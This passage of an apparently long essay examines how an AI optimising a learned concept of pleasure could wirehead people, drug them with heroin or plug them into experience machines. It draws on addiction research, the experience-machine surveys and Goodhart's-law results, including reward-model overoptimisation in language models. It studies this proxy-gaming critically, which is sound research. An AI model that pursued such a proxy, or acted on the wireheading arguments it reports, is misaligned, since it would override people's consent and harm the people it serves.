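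How much opioids raise dopamine in people is disputed. Critics of the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction cite a study in which 50 milligrams of heroin gave addicted users a euphoric high with no measurable release of dopamine. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, reply that these users were on methadone, a substitute opioid, and had taken their last dose only a day before, so tolerance may have hidden the effect. They add that the brain scans are insensitive, and that the 8–9% change morphine produced in other volunteers' readings might reflect a fivefold rise in dopamine. This dispute is about what drives people to take heroin. The heroin study supports Robinson and Berridge's view that dopamine isn't what makes the drug pleasant, because the users felt a high without a detectable rise in dopamine.

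The electrode experiments may also reflect wanting rather than pleasure. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* recounts how later work built a consensus that dopamine neurons are crucial to self-stimulation. If the current mainly increases wanting, each pulse may leave the animal wanting another, and a rat could press thousands of times an hour without enjoying it much. The narcoleptic man's impatience fits this explanation, as does Heath's failure to produce an orgasm in any of the 54 patients he reported on in 1964. *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes* gives that figure and mentions continuing disagreement about whether septal stimulation causes pleasure or only craving.

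B-19's euphoria makes it likely that electrodes sometimes gave pleasure. Olds estimated that his electrodes excited cells at least half a millimetre away, so a single electrode could affect both processes, in proportions that depend on where its tip is.

Some researchers think the separation between wanting and liking matters less than Berridge and Robinson suggest. A 2025 review, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, accepts that it happens but treats it as a departure from the norm, often due to artificial interference with dopamine. That is a reasonable caution about ordinary life, in which people mostly want what they like. It is less reassuring about an AI that puts electrodes into brains, because that is artificial interference.

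### Tolerance and withdrawal

According to the traditional account of addiction, drugs become less pleasant with use. Opponent-process theory explains why. The drug first produces a pleasant effect, and the brain then produces an unpleasant one to restore its balance. With repeated use, the pleasant effect stays the same size, but the unpleasant one grows and lasts longer. The user therefore enjoys the drug less while it is working and feels worse when it wears off, which is withdrawal. Eventually the user takes the drug mainly to stop feeling ill. On this account, an AI that tried to maximise pleasure with heroin would produce less and less pleasure over time.

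Opioids produce strong withdrawal and strong tolerance, meaning that the same dose comes to have less effect. It is less certain that the pleasure fades, and Robinson and Berridge find little evidence that it usually does. Addicts take larger doses over time, but that may be because they have become tolerant to a drug's unpleasant or disabling effects and can stand more of it. Robinson and Berridge cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which those who became addicted wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high.

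Animal evidence is harder to interpret. *Heroin and its metabolites*, a review of research on the drug, cites work in which morphine made rats more willing to stimulate their own brains, and still did so after several weeks of intermittent, increasing doses. But if self-stimulation measures wanting, we can't tell much from this about whether the rats were still enjoying themselves.

Robinson and Berridge theorise that repeated, intermittent use makes some people's dopamine systems increasingly sensitive to anything connected with the drug. The extra wanting lasts for months or years, whereas withdrawal passes in days or weeks. They estimate that 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted. So if an AI put a vulnerable person on heroin, that person would come to want the drug more and more without liking it any better, even if the pleasure didn't fade.

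### How each measure would rank electrodes and heroin

The table lists the scores we would expect, based on these experiments, from an AI trained on choices, faces or reports. The predictions for faces are the least certain because the rat studies measured reactions to tastes.

| Policy | Learned from choices | Learned from faces | Learned from reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrode that mainly raises dopamine | Very high | Little change | Mixed, from "good" to anxious |
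| Heroin, first doses | High for people who want more | High, if opioids increase liking | High, since users describe euphoria |
| Heroin, after years of addiction | Higher still | No higher than at first, perhaps lower | Depends on the question |

People's choices can differ from their reports even when the options are as simple as two buttons. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose was too small to produce any feeling, and the users said that both buttons were worthless and that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. A system that learned from their reports would score the two buttons the same, while one that learned from their choices would recommend the cocaine.

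People's choices are least reliable as evidence of pleasure when the AI can alter what people want. In another experiment that Robinson and Berridge report, researchers stimulated a rat's amygdala, a region that can activate the wanting system, whenever it came near a rod that gave painful shocks. Normal rats avoid the rod after a touch or two, but these rats kept touching it and climbed over a barrier to get back to it. When rats could choose between sugar and cocaine, pairing the same stimulation with one made them pursue it and ignore the other. An AI that scores policies by how eagerly people pursue things could therefore give a very high score to a policy that makes them want something that hurts.

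Drugs for Parkinson's disease can accidentally produce a milder version of this effect. Some stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients on them may develop strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or eating. Other patients take far more L-DOPA than their doctors prescribe, though they don't necessarily like it more than anyone else does. Someone who judged these side effects only by patients' choices would see them as improvements.

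An AI that learned about pleasure from faces would probably prefer opioids to dopamine electrodes, and that preference would bring it closer to pleasure. But it could still produce smiles artificially. A face could also show liking that the person doesn't feel, because the basic liking reaction may be unconscious. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a paper on the loss of pleasure, distinguishes this reaction from the conscious enjoyment that people report.

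Reports avoid that problem, but they depend on what we ask and when. Portenoy's patient could truthfully have said that the stimulation was pleasurable. On some days she would have said she wanted the device taken away, and on others that she wanted it back. An AI that learned from her choices would have given it back and turned up the current. That policy would fail even by a strict hedonist's standards, because it would leave her stimulating herself all day, anxious and with no guarantee of much pleasure.

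## The experience machine, and whether maximised pleasure is a failure at all

Suppose an AI solved these problems and gave people pleasure that never faded and brought no anxiety or withdrawal. Whether it would still have failed them depends on what makes a life go well. Hedonism about well-being is the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. If hedonism is true, pleasure is what a good life consists of, rather than a proxy for it, and an AI that maximises pleasure has succeeded, however odd the results look. Otherwise, the AI has increased one part of a good life and sacrificed the rest.

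For decades most philosophers thought Nozick's experience machine had settled the question against hedonism. A long footnote in Weijers (2013), *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, lists writers who treated it as a decisive refutation. The question has since become more open, largely because philosophers started asking other people what they would do.

### Nozick's argument

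In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) asks readers to imagine that neuropsychologists can stimulate your brain while you float in a tank, so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. While you are in the tank, you think everything is really happening. Everyone else can plug in too, so you needn't stay out to look after them.

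Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in, and gave three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, whereas someone who has floated in a tank for years is "an indeterminate blob", and there is no answer to whether he is brave or kind. We also want contact with something deeper than a world that people have made up. In his later version, in *The Examined Life* (1989), the choice is for life and friendly beings from another galaxy supply the machines.

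The argument runs roughly as follows. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, give a similar version of its middle steps.

1. A life in the machine contains at least as much pleasure as a life outside it.
2. If hedonism is true, the life in the machine is therefore at least as good for the person.
3. Most reasonable people would refuse the machine, even if they ignored their responsibilities to others.
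4. The best explanation of their refusal is that something besides pleasure makes a life go well.
5. So hedonism is probably false.

Hedonists mostly attack the fourth step. Lorenzo Buscicchi, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, points out that what most people value doesn't settle what is valuable. Most people value wealth, but someone who doesn't isn't necessarily making a mistake. The argument therefore depends on the refusals being good evidence of what is valuable, and it is weaker if something else explains them better.

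A few philosophers also reject the first step. Bramble argued in 2016 that artificial intelligence was too primitive to supply the pleasures of love and friendship. Belshaw thought that to make you believe you were a mountaineer and a great novelist, a machine would have to alter your memory so much that the person enjoying the experience might not be you. Buscicchi replies that both ignore the terms of Nozick's thought experiment, which stipulate that the machine works perfectly and its user survives. This is a fair defence of the thought experiment, but Belshaw's objection would still matter to someone about to enter a real machine.

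### What people choose

Weijers gave Nozick's 1974 version of the experience machine to 79 first-year students in New Zealand, and 66 of them (84%) chose reality. Philosophers answer similarly. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey (*Survey Results*), 77% of 1,642 respondents said they would not enter the machine and 13% said they would. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers later wondered whether they should have asked if it is rational to enter. Someone who found the machine repulsive but could see the case for entering it might have answered that question differently.

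Some people refuse to plug in because they don't trust the machine. When Weijers asked his students for their reasons, 34% of those who chose reality had rejected part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Philosophical training doesn't seem to help much with this. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr (2018) found that 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had either rejected part of the story or imagined things that weren't in it, against 39% of other people. But distrust can't explain most of the refusals. Excluding a third of Weijers's 66 refusers still leaves 44, against 13 people who would plug in.

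Status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are, is a more serious rival explanation. De Brigard tested for it in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010) by asking American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all along and could now unplug. When real life meant a maximum-security prison, only 3 of 24 students chose to leave. When it meant being a millionaire in Monaco, half still preferred to stay. In another version, which said only that life outside would be nothing like the life they knew, 59% stayed. When Smith put a similar question to a more varied group of people in two countries, 71% chose to stay.

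De Brigard concluded that people want to keep the life they have, real or not. In De Brigard (2025), *Reality Doesn't Matter*, he still holds this view and adds that people dislike risk. His experiment has some problems, however. It doesn't remove status quo bias, but makes it favour the machine instead. The prison case is also a poor test of whether reality matters, because someone can value reality and still not want to spend his life in a cell for it; Nozick had explicitly set aside comparisons with dire alternatives. Smith added that the students who unplugged would lose everybody they knew, which is a perfectly good reason to stay. (If they stayed for friends who never existed, though, that is quite a concession to the machine.)

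Weijers tried to build a fairer case. In it, a stranger called Boris learns that he has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and that nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one for the rest of his life. Weijers asked 77 students which would be best for Boris himself, ignoring his family and friends, and 54.5% chose the machine.

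An earlier run of this experiment, in 2011, gives a rough idea of how much the status quo contributed. When Boris had already spent half of his life in a machine, 75 of 124 students (60%) said he should choose it. When he had only been offered a permanent place, 45 of 93 (48%) did, so his history made a difference of about 12 percentage points. The gap between that 48% and the 16% of students who would plug in themselves is much bigger. The wording differed in several ways, so we can't be sure what caused this gap, but Löhr also mentions people who refuse the machine for themselves and would advise a stranger to enter. They may think more clearly about strangers, or care less whether a stranger's life is real.

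### More pleasure, or the same amount

In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) points out that Weijers's result doesn't support hedonism even if we take it at face value. Boris's life in the machine would be far more enjoyable than his real one. Somebody who picks it may think that reality matters, but that this much extra pleasure matters more. Hedonism makes the much stronger claim that reality doesn't matter except as a source of pleasure.

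So Rowland rewrote the story to make the two lives equally happy and put it to 81 people online. Of these, 73 (90%) said Boris should choose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. Buscicchi objects that Rowland offered no option for "equally good", which is what a hedonist ought to answer. But Rowland had asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference which life Boris chose.

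A better objection is the freebie problem, as Weijers and Nicholls call it. If the two lives are equally pleasant, choosing reality means giving up no pleasure, so somebody who is 99% sure that hedonism is true should still choose it in case hedonism is false. Rowland's result may therefore show only that people aren't certain of hedonism, not that they would give up much pleasure for reality.

That is a sound objection to using the result to refute hedonism, but it doesn't justify building an AI that maximises pleasure. Such an AI would give reality no weight. Given a choice between a real friend and an equally enjoyable imitation, it would supply whichever took fewer resources, and it would replace every real friend in the world for the slightest gain in pleasure. Even people who only suspect that reality matters have good reason to object.

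In a study closer to drugs and electrodes, Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that 29% of people accepted a short version of Nozick's machine, but 53% accepted a pill in its place. Buscicchi thinks the two aren't comparable, because the pill changes how people feel without changing what they perceive. People who took it would keep their real jobs and friends, but feel better about them than the facts justified. The result suggests that many people mind losing contact with reality more than they mind unearned good feelings.

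In *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, Inglis (2021) thought that Nozick's machine was too attractive to be a good test of hedonism, because it offers a rich imaginary life as well as pleasure. Her machine gives only a constant high like that of heroin, and every sentient being is attached to one. She asked people at a Chinese university whether this was a good future that we should desire to achieve, and 5.3% said yes. Buscicchi suspects that asking about everyone at once triggers moral judgements rather than judgements about well-being, and that some people imagine the high as boring or disgusting. Both are possible, but of all the questions in these surveys, hers is the closest to the one that Hibbard's machine would raise, because that machine would choose for everybody.

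### Whether refusal is evidence about well-being

A hedonist can accept all these figures but deny that they show what is good for people. We care about more than our own well-being, and Löhr's philosophers gave reasons like "I cannot ignore my husband and son", although Nozick had told readers to set such concerns aside. De Lazari-Radek and Singer similarly explain why people prefer a real life to an equally pleasant fake one. They argue that the real life is morally better because it does some good in the world, and that we mistakenly conclude it is also better for the person living it.

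Nozick's 1989 discussion contains a case that is harder to explain this way. A man is proud of his art, his marriage and his children. In fact the critics snicker behind his back, his wife has secret affairs and his children detest him, but he never finds out. Few of us would wish such a life on our own children, however pleasant it felt. Morality doesn't seem to explain our reluctance, since the man could do as much good as he would if the admiration were sincere. The deception seems to be bad for him.

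Hedonists may answer that such reactions are unreliable, because we can't observe what produces them. People's reluctance to go to the dentist, for example, doesn't show that dentistry is bad for them. But hedonists rely on reactions of this kind too, since the belief that pleasure is good for people also comes from considering cases and finding it obvious. A hedonist who wants to keep that belief and discard the one about the deceived man has to show that the second is less reliable. The surveys don't show this, but they do show that people's answers vary a good deal with the wording, which is a reason for both sides to be less confident.

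Silverstein offered a more ambitious reply in 2000, arguing that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay out of the machine, so even someone who refuses is ultimately pursuing pleasure. This argument relies on psychological hedonism, the claim that only pleasure motivates us. That theory is different from hedonism about well-being, and laboratory evidence can count for or against it.

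Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses such evidence in a two-step argument aimed at people who think a safe AI could simply maximise pleasure. He first asks whether they would let scientists attach them to a machine that gives them maximal, "beyond-orgasmic" pleasure for an abnormally long life, and then fire them into deep space where nobody can interfere. Most say no. They also want to visit Costa Rica, have good sex and see the people they love succeed.

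Because people can misjudge their own desires, Muehlhauser then turns to brain research on wanting and liking. In one example, rats had never been short of salt, and so had never enjoyed an intensely salty taste. The first time they were short of salt, they wanted it at once, so their desire can't have come from remembered pleasure. He concludes that people don't act for pleasure alone, and that an AI that maximised pleasure would therefore not give them what they want.

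The second step is a good reply to Silverstein, but it can't refute hedonism about well-being. Even if something other than pleasure motivates us, getting it may not be good for us. The cocaine users Robinson and Berridge describe pressed a button for a dose too small to feel, and few people would say their lives went better for it. The case against hedonism still depends on the first step, which is open to the usual doubts about thought experiments.

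### What the rival theories imply

Hedonism has two main rivals. Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, and many versions count only what she would want if she were well informed. Objective-list theories hold that several things are good for people whether or not they want them, typically friendship, knowledge and achievement, and usually pleasure. Nozick leans towards the objective-list view. He insists that being connected to reality matters "whether or not we desire it", and that we desire it because it matters.

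The table applies the three theories to the policies that an AI might choose.

| Policy | Hedonism | Desire theories | Objective-list theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wired smile | Bad: no pleasure, probably pain | Bad: almost nobody wants it | Bad: adds nothing on the list |
| Electrode that mainly raises wanting | Bad: little pleasure, some anxiety | Bad, unless desires that the AI created count | Bad |
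| Electrode that gives lasting pleasure | Good | Bad for most people, good for those who wanted it | More pleasure, but little else |
| Heroin | Good while the pleasure outweighs the harm | Bad for most people; an addict's desires conflict | Some pleasure, at great cost to the rest |
| Experience machine | Good | Bad for most people, good for those who wanted it | More pleasure, but no real friends or achievements |

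Wiring people's faces into smiles does them no good on any theory of well-being. It gives them no pleasure, satisfies none of their desires and supplies neither friendship nor knowledge. So we don't need to refute hedonism to show that an AI that does this has learned the wrong concept.

The theories disagree about policies that produce real pleasure. A strict hedonist objects to heroin only because overdoses, withdrawal and lost decades reduce the total pleasure it produces, so she would have no objection to a drug without those harms. On the other theories, giving people this improved drug would still be a proxy failure, because the AI would have the right concept of pleasure but the wrong target.

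Desire theories give weaker grounds for rejecting the machine than they appear to. Buscicchi points out that they imply the machine is good for the minority who want to plug in, although most people think that a life in it isn't good for anybody. They also have trouble with desires that the AI produces. If a drug makes somebody crave another dose every morning and the supply is reliable, each dose satisfies a strong desire, so a simple desire theory would count it as a benefit. A desire theorist can avoid this by ignoring desires that the AI has caused, or by counting only what the person wanted beforehand, but then needs a way to tell a corrupted desire from an ordinary change of mind.

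An objective list doesn't guarantee a refusal either, since pleasure is usually on it. If pleasure carries enough weight, a blissful enough tank can outweigh the loss of everything else. This is how Rowland explains why the students sent Boris to the machine. On most of these theories, somebody in constant agony would be better off in the tank. Even so, an AI with such a list would keep real friendships when that meant giving up little or no pleasure, which an AI that counts only pleasure has no reason to do.

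### Whether consent changes the verdict

The person in Nozick's thought experiment chooses to enter the machine, and in the 1974 version can reconsider every two years, but the AI in the predicted failure might maximise pleasure without asking anyone.

For a hedonist, consent makes no difference to how good the resulting life is, apart from any distress that force causes. She may still think it wrong to force people, because hedonism about well-being is a theory of what is good for a person, not of what others may do to her. The surveys don't settle whether forcing people is wrong either, because the students who picked the machine for Boris were judging what he should choose, not whether somebody should put him there while he was asleep.

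Consent matters more on a desire theory because it is good evidence of what a person wants, though how good depends on when the AI asks. Heath's patient B-19 protested when the researchers disconnected him, and Portenoy's patient kept demanding her device back. An AI could get almost anyone to agree by stimulating them first and asking afterwards. Agreement given beforehand by someone who understands the offer is much stronger evidence.

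Free choice may be one of the goods on an objective list, so consent makes entering the machine less bad, but it doesn't restore the other goods the person gives up. Nozick also doubted that anyone in the machine would make choices at all.

There is a reasonable case for letting informed volunteers use such a machine, especially if they can leave. About one philosopher in eight says they would go in. But an AI that maximises pleasure has no reason to stop at volunteers. Buscicchi notes that hedonistic utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible for everyone, should normally refuse the machine because they can do more good outside by helping other people. They no longer have that reason if an AI is going to plug in everybody and there will be no later generations to look after.

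### Wanting it after reflection

What people want now may differ from what they would want if they thought about it for longer. In a 2025 exchange with Byrnes about Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton, Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI and philosophy, said he found it "pretty plausible" that people will end up wanting wireheading after enough reflection. The wireheading might involve electrodes or something more elaborate, such as virtual reality with artificial friends. Dai regards wireheading as the default unless we have reasons to avoid it.

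Dai gives two reasons not to wirehead yet. We are unsure about our values, and may still discover that something other than pleasure matters in itself. We could also have more pleasure, and of better quality, if we waited until we had more resources and security. He expects both reasons to disappear eventually, and thinks we may not have found any others by then.

This is a prediction about where reflection leads, and Dai doesn't offer much evidence for it. The surveys can't settle it, because students who fill in a form at the end of a lecture haven't reflected for long. His default is also open to challenge, since someone who thinks friendship and knowledge are obviously good will say the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to replace them.

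Even if Dai is right, his argument doesn't justify an AI wireheading people now. In the same exchange he objects to betting the universe on one view of ethics, and wants an approach that turns out well whichever view is correct. If people conclude in a few centuries that pleasure is all that matters, they can plug in then. A hedonist would count the delay as a real loss, since everyone who dies in the meantime will have missed the bliss. But if an AI plugs everyone in first and hedonism is false, there may be nobody left outside the machines to notice the mistake.

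## Why an optimiser pushes a learned concept to extreme cases

Suppose an AI has the goal of maximising felt pleasure and a fixed budget to spend on it. Spending the budget on ordinary help, such as visits to lonely people and treatment for bad backs, would produce 10 units of pleasure, while spending it on heroin would produce 90. If the AI cannot conceive of supplying heroin, it will choose ordinary help, and its builders will probably think they have taught it to be kind. Once it can conceive of supplying heroin and can get some, it will switch to heroin, even though its goal has not changed.

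### What a wider option set does

Let *U* be the score that the learned concept gives a policy, and let *V* be how good the policy really is. The AI chooses the policy with the highest *U* from its options. Adding options can never lower the highest *U*, because the old options remain. But new options can raise or lower the *V* of the chosen policy by any amount.

At first, maximising the learned concept may well make people better off. Suppose the AI learns a better way to treat bad backs, which produces 14 units for the same money. It adopts this treatment, and everyone is better off. It then learns how to supply heroin. Its builders can therefore infer little about what it will do with the next option from a record of improvement as it becomes more capable.

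We might hope that the AI would at least divide the money. If it spends a share *x* on heroin and the rest on ordinary help, the total pleasure is

*10(1 − x) + 90x = 10 + 80x*

which keeps rising until *x* is 1, so ordinary help gets nothing. The gap needn't be as large as 80, either. If heroin produced 11 units instead of 90, the AI would still spend the whole budget on it.

Diminishing returns can lead to a mixture only if they are steep enough. If heroin produces *90√x* units, the first doses produce the most pleasure, but the last pound spent on it buys pleasure at a rate of 45, against 10 for ordinary help, so the AI again spends everything on heroin. It would fund some ordinary help only if the last pound spent on heroin bought less pleasure than the first pound spent on ordinary help.

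### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The heroin example illustrates one way a proxy can fail when it is optimised. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In their basic model, a regulator cares about a goal but can see only a metric, and accepts only states of the world in which the metric is above some threshold.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the AI tries 1,000 leisure programmes on small groups and picks the one whose members report the most pleasure. It is probably a good programme, but its members were probably also lucky with the weather or already cheerful. When the AI offers it to everybody, it will produce less pleasure per person than the trial suggested. Every inexact proxy has this fault, but on its own it is mild, since the top-scoring programme is usually still a better bet than the others.

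In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the world into a region where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions. In one, the learned relationship was only approximately right, and the approximation gets worse further out. An AI that has watched people enjoy a glass or two of wine at dinner might conclude that more wine makes for a better evening, and serve each guest three bottles, which would make them ill. In the other version, a different process takes over at the extremes. Within the ordinary range, more pleasure tends to go with a better life because it comes from things like good company and good news. Pleasure beyond that range may come only from an electrode, in which case it is not evidence of a better life.

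Causal Goodhart happens when somebody intervenes on the metric, or on something connected to it, without affecting the goal. Pleasure causes smiles, so an AI that wires people's faces into smiles changes the metric but not the pleasure. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher who changes the grades. They also describe interventions on an intermediate step, and the experience machine is a good example. In ordinary life, achieving something leads people to believe they have achieved it, and the belief gives them pleasure. The machine produces the belief directly, so pleasure goes up but is no longer connected to achievement.

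The last form, adversarial Goodhart, requires a second agent with its own goals. If the AI pays clinics according to how happy their patients say they are, some clinics will start handing out opioids. Manheim and Garrabrant call cases like this cobra effects, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect the British reward for dead ones.

These forms often occur together. Stimulating the brain with electrodes is an example of both extremal Goodhart, because it pushes pleasure outside its usual range, and causal Goodhart, because it bypasses the usual causes of pleasure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper about agents that are part of the world they act on, notes that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because a system's behaviour changes sharply as it is scaled up.

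### When the error is ordinary noise

How much damage noise can do depends on its distribution. Suppose that the concept's score is the true value of a policy plus an error *X*:

*U = V + X*

Suppose also that *V* and *X* are independent and that each has a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then a policy that scores *t* has an expected true value of *t/2*, because *V* and *X* have the same distribution and so contribute equally to *t* on average.

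If the true value and the error have different variances, the true value's expected share of the score is its variance divided by the sum of the two variances. If the error has three times the variance of the true value, the expected true value is *t/4*.

An AI that optimises this proxy does worse than it appears to, but it still does well. If it picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 policies, the expected true value is about 2.3, compared with 3.2 if it could select on the true value directly. With a million policies, the figures are about 3.4 and 4.9. In this model, more optimisation always raises the expected true value, so anyone who worries about electrodes needs to explain why the model doesn't apply.

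### When the error has heavy tails

One reason might be that the error has heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. If the true value and the error both follow bell curves, a very high score most likely comes from a fairly high true value plus a fairly high error, because a huge value of either is so rare. When the error is heavy-tailed, the most likely cause is instead a single enormous error.

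For example, suppose the true value is still standard normal, but the error exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*³ for any *x* above 1. A policy could score at least 10 because its error is at least 10, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000, or because its true value and error are both at least 5, which has a probability of only about 2 in a billion. Among policies that score at least 10, the expected true value is about 0.3. Among those that score at least 100, it is about 0.03. If the error were also standard normal, these figures would be slightly over 5 and 50.

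Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. Suppose the true value and the error are independent, the error has a heavy and fairly well-behaved tail, and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail. Then, as the threshold on the score rises without limit, the expected true value of the policies that pass it falls back to the average for all policies. They also prove that if the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as the threshold rises.

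El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* about errors that follow a power law, like the one in the example. If the error has a thicker tail than the target, a higher score goes with a lower true value among the top-scoring options.

"Catastrophic" is a strong word for the heavy-tailed result, in which the AI gains nothing by optimising but does no worse than if it had picked a policy at random. If the error is independent of the target, selecting for a high score can't push the expected true value below average. Electrodes in everybody's brain would be far below average, so independent error can't be the main explanation for them, however heavy its tails.

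The independence assumption fails in cases like heroin, where the same act raises the score and ruins the rest of the person's life. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent, and show with an example that light tails alone do not prevent the problem. Suppose the concept scores very good and very bad policies exactly right but is unreliable about middling ones. Even if its errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the highest scores will mostly go to middling policies, and selecting harder for high scores will eventually stop raising the expected true value.

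Capping the score doesn't solve the problem either. If a concept's scores can't exceed 1, its errors can't be heavy-tailed. But the concept that scored a wedding at 0.85 and an electrode at 0.99 had such a cap, and the AI maximising it still chose the electrode.

### Goods that compete for the same resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains why achieving a high score might make everything else worse. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each. Increasing any attribute uses up limited resources, and each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a goal that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot changes the world step by step to score as high as it can on that goal.

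The paper's first theorem is that if the robot's process settles down, every attribute its goal leaves out ends up at its minimum. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on something its goal includes, and score higher, so the process would not have settled down yet.

This needn't be a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable. The second theorem gives the condition for unlimited harm. Suppose that, for every level of overall well-being, the set of feasible states of the world that reach it is bounded, meaning that no attribute in the set can go to infinity in either direction. Then optimising any incomplete goal will eventually push well-being down to any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that there is no such guarantee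 without the boundedness condition.

Their example is a website that recommends content, but it is easy to adapt to pleasure. Suppose that a person's well-being is the sum of four goods: pleasure, friendship, achievement and health. None can fall below 0, and each uses resources equal to its square, with 100 units available in total. She starts with 2 units of pleasure and 5 of each of the others, so her well-being is 17 and she uses 79 units of resources. An AI that maximises pleasure can use the 21 spare units to raise her pleasure from 2 to 5, which brings her well-being to 20, the highest possible total. After that, it can increase her pleasure only by reducing the other three goods. It continues until she has 10 units of pleasure and nothing else, which leaves her well-being at 10, well below the 17 she started with.

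| Stage | Pleasure | Friendship, achievement and health | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 5 each | 17 |
| Spare resources used up | 5 | 5 each | 20 |
| Pleasure at its maximum | 10 | 0 each | 10 |

The learned concept of pleasure works as a proxy until the AI can no longer increase a person's pleasure without sacrificing other things that matter to her. Somebody who checked on her before then would find her happier and otherwise no worse off.

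The model's weak point is its assumption that goods only compete. In practice they often help one another, and friendship is one of the best sources of pleasure. An AI that maximised pleasure would look after people's friendships for as long as that was the most efficient way to please them. The theorem therefore applies best to an AI that has found a more efficient source of pleasure and no longer needs the friendships, so here too the outcome depends on the options the AI has.

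Harm also depends on what people really want. Armstrong makes this point in *All I know is Goodhart* with a factory that is meant to make nails but is given the goal of making straight pieces of metal. A powerful AI with that goal would make a vast number of pieces and hardly any nails. If the owner's true goal had been twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, this result would have suited him very well. The mathematics allows for such an owner, and we rule him out because we know what factory owners are like. Similarly, using electrodes to give people pleasure counts as a disaster only if hedonism is false.

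### The angle between two goals

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) describes the same turning point geometrically. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each situation. A reward function is a direction in the same space, and a policy's total reward depends on how far its point lies in that direction. The proxy and the true reward are two directions with an angle between them.

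An agent that improves its proxy reward as fast as possible moves straight in the proxy's direction until it reaches a boundary of the set of possible policies. This also increases the true reward, as long as the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. The set has boundaries because an agent can't do everything at once. When the agent reaches one, it has to turn and move along it, still gaining proxy reward but more slowly. At the next boundary it turns again. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the agent never gains proxy reward faster on a later stretch of the path than on an earlier one, so its direction of travel never gets closer to the proxy's direction and usually gets further from it.

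The agent may eventually move in a direction that reduces the true reward. If *θ* is the angle between the true reward and the proxy, this can happen only after the agent's path has turned more than 90° − *θ* away from the proxy's direction. A better proxy has a smaller *θ*, so the path can turn further before the true reward can start to fall.

The person with four goods is an example, although the limit on her resources is a curved surface rather than a set of flat walls. The direction that increases only pleasure is 60 degrees from the one that increases all four goods equally, so the AI can turn by up to 30 degrees before her well-being can fall. It first moves straight towards more pleasure and reaches the limit when she has 5 units of each good. To keep increasing her pleasure, it then has to turn by exactly 30 degrees. Because the surface curves, every further step turns it more, and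 her well-being falls.

A wide angle between two goals therefore doesn't show up before an agent reaches the limits of what it can do. The first stretch of the path would have been an improvement whether the goal was pleasure alone or all four goods.

### Measurements on language models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured this rise and fall in GPT-3 series language models, which are far weaker than today's.

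Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the human judges with a large reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model. They used 100,000 of its comparisons between pairs of answers to train and check smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

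The experiments used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that its answers score higher on the proxy. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell.

The curves fit simple formulas. Let *d* measure how far the optimised answers have moved from the original model's. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The gold score is

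*d(α − βd)* for best-of-*n* sampling

*d(α − β* log *d)* for reinforcement learning

where *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. If *α* were 1 and *β* were 0.1, for instance, the best-of-*n* curve would peak at a distance of 5 and be back where it started at a distance of 10. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

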